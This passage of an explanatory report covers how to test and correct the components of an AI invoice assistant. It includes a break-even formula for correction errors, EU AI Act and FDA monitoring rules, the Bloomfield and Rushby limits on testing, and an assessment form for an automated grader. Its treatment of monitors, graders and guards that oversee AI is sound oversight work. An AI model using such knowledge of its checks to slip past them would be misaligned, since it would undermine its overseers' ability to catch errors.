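The same correction process helps the poor component a great deal and makes the good one slightly worse. The break-even point, where repairs and breakages are equal, is

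e0 = φ·ρ / (rd·rp + φ·ρ) = 0.01 / 0.49 ≈ 2.04%

Running the process again wouldn't lower the error rate any further. If the rates stayed the same, repeated correction would bring the error rate to 2.04 per cent, whether it started above or below that level.

Polat and colleagues saw this kind of harm when they tested 35 physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had every constant right before correction, so correction could only lower their accuracy. It fell to 97.1 and 94.3 per cent. These drops are small enough to be due to chance, but every new error followed a false alarm. When the researchers updated a reference that used an old convention for one constant, the harm to these two models disappeared.

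A firm with a good component should keep checking it, so that it notices if the component gets worse, but should change what happens after a flag. If a flagged decision stands until a clerk has looked up the signed contract, and this lowers ρ from 0.2 to 0.02, the break-even point falls to about 0.2 per cent. Raising detection from 60 to 90 per cent would lower it only to about 1.4 per cent. Preventing bad repairs can therefore matter more than finding more errors when a component is already good, even though detection is the bottleneck for a poor one.

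The break-even point is uncertain. Two breakages in ten false alarms are compatible with a true ρ from about 3 to 56 per cent, which puts break-even between roughly 0.3 and 5.5 per cent. The assessor would need many more sound cases to narrow that range. The formula also gives every error the same weight, but preventing one duplicate payment of £12,000 may well be worth delaying several honest invoices by a day.

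### What the rules require

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, has two provisions that sound similar to the requirement. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later operation, which the Act calls feedback loops. The invoice assistant would create such a loop if it retrained on its own mistaken approvals. The provision requires developers to limit these loops, but it doesn't require a feedback path for reporting errors.

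Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closer, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to do post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing performance data for as long as a system is in use. Article 20 separately requires providers to act if they find that a system breaks the rules.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act after technical standards and national supervision fell behind schedule. According to the trade body Leaseurope, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review explains.

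The start date for post-market monitoring is less clear. The amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* postpones parts of the Act's third chapter, which contains Article 15 and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is in a different chapter, so it seems to fall under the general date of 2 August 2026. But until the classification rules apply, it is unclear which systems Article 72 could bind.

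A narrower duty to correct takes effect sooner, on 2 December 2026, when the Act will ban AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Under the regulation, these safeguards should prevent such outputs and correct misuse that someone observes or reports. For the systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can also demand access and explanations, order a company to comply within a set period, and impose daily penalties if it doesn't.

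A manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change a medical device significantly, which makes repairing an AI model slow. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its original application. The plan should state the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, but the plan doesn't cover repairs that nobody foresaw.

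| Rule | Check | Update | Feedback path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, feedback loops | Not specifically | Measures against harmful loops | Restricts one harmful kind |
| AI Act, post-market monitoring | Yes, for the system as a whole | Left to Article 20 | Data must reach the provider |
| AI Act, safeguards against sexual images | Misuse that someone observes or reports | Yes | Partly, through reports of misuse |
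| FDA change control plan | Tests of each planned change | Yes, if planned | No |

Separate FDA rules on reporting injuries and malfunctions cover some of what the plan omits. But none of the provisions in the table requires a firm to list its components, find which one caused an error, or measure whether its evaluators make the same mistakes. A provider could comply with all of them and still have a grader whose engineer never hears about its errors. The invoice assistant is probably not a high-risk system and is not a medical device, so these rules would hardly affect it.

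### What a pass cannot show

If the firm repairs its weak components, repeats the test with more faults, and passes, it still doesn't know that the assistant is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testing alone can establish little when failures have to be very rare. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about 50%.

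One way to get that figure is to treat every possible failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance of m more hours without a failure is then n/(n + m), which is one half when m = n. If the assistant has gone 30 days without a serious wrong payment, its chance of going another 365 days without one is 30/395, or about 8 per cent.

Aircraft must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. An invoice office can accept far more failures, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even one in a thousand is demanding. The tests have to be a random sample of the work the system will really do, each result has to be judged correctly, and the future has to resemble the past. Planted faults are not a random sample of that work, and the firm retrains its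 model every week, so future results may not resemble past ones.

Engineers certify aircraft by understanding the design well enough to be confident that it contains few faults. That confidence lets them predict further ahead from the same amount of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that n hours without a failure can then support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present because its internal workings are opaque. They prefer to surround the AI with simpler guards that engineers can verify in the usual way. For the invoice firm, a guard might be a short program that blocks any payment above the contract price, whatever the decision model outputs.

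Testing each component separately can also miss failures that no single component causes. Suppose two departments each run a copy of the assistant, and a supplier sends the same invoice to both. Each copy reads it correctly, finds the right contract and a signed delivery note, and approves it, so the firm pays twice. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, in which people went to prison because of faulty accounting software, as an example of a system failure. The faults were difficult to prove, which is one reason Bloomfield and Rushby want logs treated as critical. The firm should add its logs to the component list.

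Still, there is a good argument for correcting faults while a system is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults substantially improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the system keeps running in the meantime. Passing the test is evidence that the firm can find and repair faults like the planted ones. It doesn't show that the next fault will be like them, or that the first failure will be tolerable.

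A pass also goes out of date, so after major changes the assessor should repeat both the test and the exercise that measures whether the model still learns from correction.

### A form for each component

The assessor can record each verdict on one page. She should complete the first eight entries before planting anything, so nobody can adjust the limits to fit the results. This is the grader's form.

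| Entry | Automated grader |
|---|---|
| Version and owner | Instructions of 3 March; grader engineer |
| What it should produce | A correct verdict on each decision |
| Reference, and its known weaknesses | Reviewers' verdicts, based on signed contracts; wrong in about 3% of cases |
| Check, and how often it runs | Reviewers mark 40 verdicts afresh every month |
| Error overlap between the component and its evaluator | Not yet measured |
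| Update, and who may make it | The engineer edits the instructions; the assistant has no access |
| Path and deadline | Reviewers to spreadsheet to engineer; 30 days |
| Limits for a pass | 80% of faults repaired on time; no more than 1% of sound verdicts broken |
| Faults planted, and faults that changed an output | 10 and 10 |
| Detected, attributed, delivered, repaired | 7, 7, 1, 1 |
| Repair rate, with 95% interval | 10% (0% to 45%) |
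| Sound verdicts tested, flagged, broken | 40, 2, 0 |
| Other components the update affects | Decision model, through the retraining job |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Where most faults were lost | Delivery |
| Repair needed, owner and date | Attach the invoices to the spreadsheet; team leader; 1 June |
| Next test | After that repair, or any change to the grader's model |

A verdict of "not shown" doesn't count as a pass. A blank entry, such as the grader's unmeasured error overlap, should also prevent a pass.
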